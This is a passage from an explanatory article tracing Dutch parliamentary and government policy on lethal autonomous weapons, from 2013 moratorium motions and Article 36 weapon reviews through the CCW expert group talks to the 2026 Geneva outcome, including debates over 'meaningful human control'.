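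The SP suggested that states had banned mines, biological weapons and chemical weapons partly because these weapons lacked meaningful human control. The cabinet disagreed, saying that states had banned them because of their effects, such as unnecessary suffering or harm that does not distinguish between soldiers and civilians. The two reasons are hard to separate for landmines, which harm civilians indiscriminately largely because nobody decides who sets them off.

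### Two motions and a mistake about the Red Cross

The lower house voted twice on a moratorium before the cabinet published its policy. On 14 November 2013, Van Ojik asked the government in *Motie van het lid Van Ojik* (2013) to follow Heyns's call and institute a moratorium on the development, transfer, introduction and use of fully autonomous robot weapons. He argued that these weapons threatened the right to life. According to the Tweede Kamer's record, the house rejected the motion on 3 December, with GroenLinks, the SP, D66, the ChristenUnie, the Party for the Animals and the pensioners' party 50PLUS voting in favour.

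His party colleague Grashoff (2015), in *Motie van het lid Grashoff*, put the same text to the house on 19 November 2015, after the advisers had reported but before the cabinet had responded. The house rejected this motion too, on 24 November. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Begroting Buitenlandse Zaken* lists GroenLinks, the SP, the Party for the Animals, 50PLUS and the small Kuzu/Öztürk group in favour. D66 and the ChristenUnie no longer supported the proposal. The advisers' report may have persuaded them, but neither party explained its vote on this motion that day, and D66 was still asking about a moratorium the following April.

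Both motions asked the Dutch government to act, and Heyns had addressed his call to every state, but the cabinet discussed only an international moratorium. The Netherlands could have suspended its own development and use of these weapons without other states' consent, so opposition in Geneva was no argument against a national moratorium. The country would have given up little at first, since the cabinet said that it neither owned autonomous weapons nor planned to acquire any.

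Before the second vote, Koenders had advised the house to reject the motion. According to the debate record, the Tweede Kamer's *27e vergadering, donderdag 19 november 2015* (2015), he cited the social and humanitarian benefits of robotics, which he had seen on UN missions, and said that the International Red Cross considered a moratorium unfeasible and unworkable. In March 2016, he and Hennis-Plasschaert repeated that the ICRC shared their view that a moratorium was unfeasible.

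In April 2015 the ICRC had said only that it was not calling for a ban or a moratorium "at this time", not that either was unfeasible. The Netherlands Red Cross told the cabinet that the ICRC had taken no position on feasibility and was asking states to examine the legal and ethical questions further. The cabinet passed this on to parliament in its answers of 30 May 2016, six months after the vote. The correction does not affect the arguments about dual use and verification, but it means the cabinet could no longer cite the support of the ICRC, whose opinion carries unusual weight on the law of war.

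### Legal reviews in place of new rules

The cabinet relied mainly on Article 36 reviews of new weapons instead of a moratorium. The Defence Ministry's Advisory Committee on International Law and the Use of Conventional Weapons carries out these reviews and advises the minister. The advisers wanted the committee to review autonomous weapons strictly and to use meaningful human control as a benchmark.

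GroenLinks asked for a debate on the principle before the armed forces bought any autonomous weapon. In its answers to the Tweede Kamer, the cabinet offered only to add a statement to the letters parliament already received about every major equipment project above €25 million and every politically sensitive one. If a weapon had autonomous functions, the letter would state explicitly that the committee had reviewed it. This could prompt members of parliament to ask questions, but the cabinet did not promise to disclose the committee's reasoning or any conditions it had set.

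Most of the other measures were existing policy. Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert said the ministry already tested new weapons extensively and required special training for crews of highly automated systems such as Goalkeeper and Patriot. They also agreed that designers should build weapons so that users get the information they need in time and it is clear who is responsible for what.

PAX and the SP both doubted the reviews, because landmines and cluster munitions had passed them before states banned those weapons. The cabinet confirmed this, but explained that the weapons were still legal at the time and that states later banned them mainly because some countries had often used them in ways considered unlawful. A review establishes whether a weapon can be used lawfully, and even an ordinary firearm that passes can be used to commit a crime. The Dutch committee can therefore attach conditions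 to its approval, for example by approving a radar-seeking weapon only for areas without civilians. The cabinet added that moral opinion about a weapon can change, and that if this leads to a ban, reviewers apply it from then on.

This is a fair account of what a review does, but it also supports the critics. The harm from landmines came from the way many armed forces used them over many years, and a national committee examining one purchase cannot prevent that. PAX added that most states carry out no reviews and that the reviews leave out ethics. The cabinet admitted that it did not fully know which countries carried out reviews, although all 174 parties to the Protocol were obliged to. Its remedy was to press other states in Geneva for more openness and to propose a guide to the existing law.

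The cabinet's remaining safeguard was to review the advice after five years. PAX thought this far too long because the 2015 open letter predicted that autonomous weapons would be possible within years rather than decades. The Labour party and D66 asked what would happen if the technology moved faster, and D66 also asked for the review criteria. The cabinet said that it could act sooner if necessary and would consider all relevant angles, but it did not say what developments would change its position. In November 2016, Grashoff (2016) of GroenLinks dropped the request for a moratorium in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Grashoff* and called for a mandate to negotiate controls on the production and use of autonomous weapons.

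## Did the policy shape the UN talks, and how did it change later?

Grashoff's motion conflicted with the position Dutch diplomats had taken in Geneva for a year. In November 2015 the Netherlands had called on the members of the CCW to replace their informal meetings on autonomous weapons with a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which would discuss the subject but not negotiate. The ministers conceded in March 2016 that the proposal did not yet have enough support. In its May answers to the Tweede Kamer, the cabinet reported that nearly all countries at the April meeting had backed a recommendation to create the group. Only China and Russia had openly expressed reservations.

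### A group that would only talk

According to the cabinet, the April meeting focused on three questions: what human control must remain, whether the CCW needs an additional protocol, and whether states should impose a moratorium on developing fully autonomous weapons. The cabinet had already rejected both the protocol and the moratorium. It wanted the new group to work on human control, including the meaning of the "wider loop", and on Article 36 reviews.

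In April, Dutch diplomats proposed an "interpretative guide" for these reviews, as the advisers had recommended. It would collect good practice on topics including the role meaningful human control should play when states review and use weapons. Such a guide explains existing law without adding to it.

The Labour party asked the cabinet about three options that the ICRC had set out for states. States could strengthen national procedures for applying humanitarian law, define weapons more precisely to show what is acceptable, or develop parameters for human control along with specific limits on autonomy. The cabinet chose the procedures and the parameters. It described the work on parameters as a deeper explanation of meaningful human control, and did not mention the limits on autonomy.

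D66 asked why the cabinet had adopted such a broad interpretation of control while the talks were still open, instead of promoting a narrower one in Geneva. The cabinet did not answer directly, and it went into the talks with its view of control largely settled.

On 24 November 2016, Grashoff introduced a motion asking the government to seek a mandate to negotiate "restrictions" on the production and use of autonomous weapons. He aimed the motion at the CCW's Fifth Review Conference, which would decide on the new group the following month. Five days later he replaced "restrictions" with *beheersing*, the word for control in the Dutch term for arms control. The revised motion still called for negotiations, but with a softer aim, since controls can be looser than restrictions.

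The conference created the GGE in December and told it to explore options and agree on possible recommendations, the kind of mandate the cabinet had preferred. Koenders later wrote that the Netherlands had worked actively for the group's creation, and there is no reason to doubt it. But by the cabinet's own account, nearly every country supported the group, and most wanted it only to hold discussions. A Dutch call for negotiations would have been unlikely to change the result either, because the CCW decides by consensus and China and Russia were wary even of a group limited to discussion.

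The Dutch also tried to influence the debate by paying for research. They funded work by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and doctoral research at the VU Amsterdam. In September 2017 they contributed to a conference on weapon reviews organised by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Experts from the VU, Leiden University and the Dutch research organisation TNO had spoken at the April 2016 meeting. This may have influenced how other delegations thought about control, but such influence rarely shows in adopted texts.

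### What states adopted by 2019

The GGE's first meeting, due in August 2017, was cancelled because the CCW was short of money. On 21 August, heads of artificial intelligence and robotics companies wrote an open letter to the CCW. They regretted the cancellation, warned of a new arms race, and urged states to find ways to prevent one and to protect civilians from misuse of autonomous weapons.

Koenders replied for the cabinet in a letter to parliament on 25 October. He shared the disappointment about the delay and said he understood the fear of weapons beyond meaningful human control, though none existed yet. The company heads had not asked for specific measures such as a moratorium, and he thought they were right not to, for much the same reasons as in 2016. Because most of the work on artificial intelligence was civilian, he wanted companies and scientists to look at it critically themselves.

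The letter listed three Dutch aims for the group's first meeting: a working definition, further discussion of meaningful human control, and a unanimous conclusion that all weapons and their use must always comply with international law. As part of the last aim, the Netherlands would press for more Article 36 reviews and for states to share information about them. In a working paper that autumn, it offered the group its advisers' definition, including the clause that nobody can stop the attack after launch. In another, written with Switzerland, it promoted weapon reviews.

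In November 2019 the members of the CCW adopted eleven guiding principles, which are not binding. By then the Dutch aims had fared as follows:

| What the Netherlands sought | What states had adopted by the end of 2019 |
|---|---|
| A formal group to discuss the subject | The GGE, with a mandate to explore options |
| A shared working definition | No definition |
| Agreement on meaningful human control | Principles on human responsibility and "human-machine interaction", without the Dutch phrase |
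| A unanimous statement that international law applies | A principle that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons |
| More reviews, and a guide to existing law | A principle on the duty to review new weapons, but no guide |

The Dutch had the most success when they asked states to confirm existing law. The result on human control is less clear. Under the principles, states should consider human responsibility across a weapon's entire life cycle, and people may interact with the machine at various stages. This is compatible with the wider loop, since the decisive human choice may come well before the attack. It is equally compatible with the position of the United States, whose own policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and which had never accepted the phrase "meaningful human control". The principles are therefore consistent with the Dutch policy, but they are not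 evidence that other states had adopted it.

### A ban and rules after all

Koenders had told parliament that in 2020 the cabinet would look at its advisers' report again. In 2021 the D66 member Salima Belhaj brought the subject back to the lower house with an initiative of her own. That December the two advisory bodies delivered a second report. The two aims in its title were regulating autonomous weapons and investing in them. The cabinet responded on 17 June 2022.

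A proposal in Geneva the following month showed how far the Dutch position had moved. The Netherlands, with Finland, France, Germany, Norway, Spain and Sweden, proposed that states commit to outlawing fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. States would also commit to regulating other lethal weapons with autonomous functions, so that people keep appropriate control and remain accountable.

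The cabinet, which had seen no need for new law in 2016, was now proposing both a prohibition and rules. However, the prohibition covered roughly the weapons that the cabinet had already rejected in 2016. A weapon that a commander releases after a proper assessment, and that nobody can then call back, would still operate within a chain of command, so it would fall under the rules instead. The proposal's practical effect therefore depended almost entirely on what those rules would require. They could set a maximum search time or require a way to abort the attack, or they could repeat the general duties that already applied.

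States can also make such commitments without a treaty. On 22 December 2022 the lower house rejected a motion in favour of one.

### The Netherlands in the chair

In 2023 the members of the CCW gave the GGE a task closer to drafting, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Netherlands chaired the group, and from 2024 it presented and revised a "rolling text" of these elements. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries supported that view.

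Chairing the talks gave the Dutch more influence over the wording than they had ever had, but everyone else had to be able to accept the result. The draft of May 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It dropped "meaningful" and added "judgement", which the Dutch advisers had considered insufficient in 2015, alongside "control".

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 states had reached consensus. In a message quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), he called this an important step in regulating the weapons, one the Netherlands had helped to shape as chair. The news agency AFP described the text as defining lethal autonomous weapons, so the Dutch had come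 much nearer to the common definition they had asked for in 2017. The document is not binding, but according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026), diplomats and arms control experts saw it as the most substantial progress in over a decade.

American and Russian diplomats also weakened the text on the last day, the Washington Post reported on 26 September. According to IANS's summary of the story, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), they forced the removal of a requirement that people review targets selected by artificial intelligence. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, lists two more deleted requirements, that the systems work predictably and reliably and that users take ethics into account. The changes were made in a closed session, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The United States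 and Russia had each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up. The Post based its account on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen.

The clause on reviewing targets directly concerns the old Dutch dispute over human control at the moment of attack, which the cabinet had refused to require in 2016. If the Post's account is right, the draft that the Dutch chair brought to the last day may have required more than the Dutch rule did, depending on whether staff could review a type of target in advance or had to review each target. But a chair's draft is a compromise between many governments, so it does not show that the Netherlands had changed its position.

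In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch wrote that the report from the talks did not reflect all the progress the group had made, but was still a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

### "Negotiate" or "elaborate"

The decision on a treaty fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had circulated a draft mandate in October. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the mandate would have states negotiate for fifteen days in 2027 and fifteen in 2028, and complete a draft protocol by the end of the talks. A group of seven countries wanted to finish in 2027.

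Support was far broader than ten years earlier, when the cabinet counted twelve countries that wanted additional restrictions. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

It was not enough. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the text changed during the final night. He writes for Lex International, a philanthropic organisation that favours a treaty, so he judges the outcome harshly, but his account of the wording is precise. The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and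 to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three the text contained neither, and states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

According to Nieuws.nl's *Landen gaan werken aan regels voor autonome wapens* (2026), the outcome is that 128 countries will work on international rules for two years but have not settled whether the rules will be binding. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the countries that had resisted binding rules. Armed forces are already using autonomous weapons in conflicts, including those in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

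Grashoff and the cabinet had disagreed over the same verb in 2016. The Dutch government's current position on it is less clear than its satisfaction with the September text. The prime minister is Rob Jetten of D66, the party that had questioned the wider loop most persistently in 2016, and The Hague Insider's *Dutch government heads to UN General Assembly with AI, ICC and Ukraine* (2026) lists artificial intelligence among his cabinet's priorities at the UN. Berendsen's announcement in September welcomed regulation but did not mention a treaty. Lex International named Brazil, Ireland and Norway as the governments leading the push for negotiations. The Netherlands' absence from that list proves little, since a country chairing the talks has reason to keep its preferences quiet.

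Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would now have to pursue rules outside the CCW. That would be a departure for the Netherlands, whose cabinet told the Tweede Kamer in 2016 that the legal discussion belonged first of all in the CCW, where every NATO country has a seat. Russia also has a seat, and under the consensus rule it can again block a binding protocol when the two years are over.
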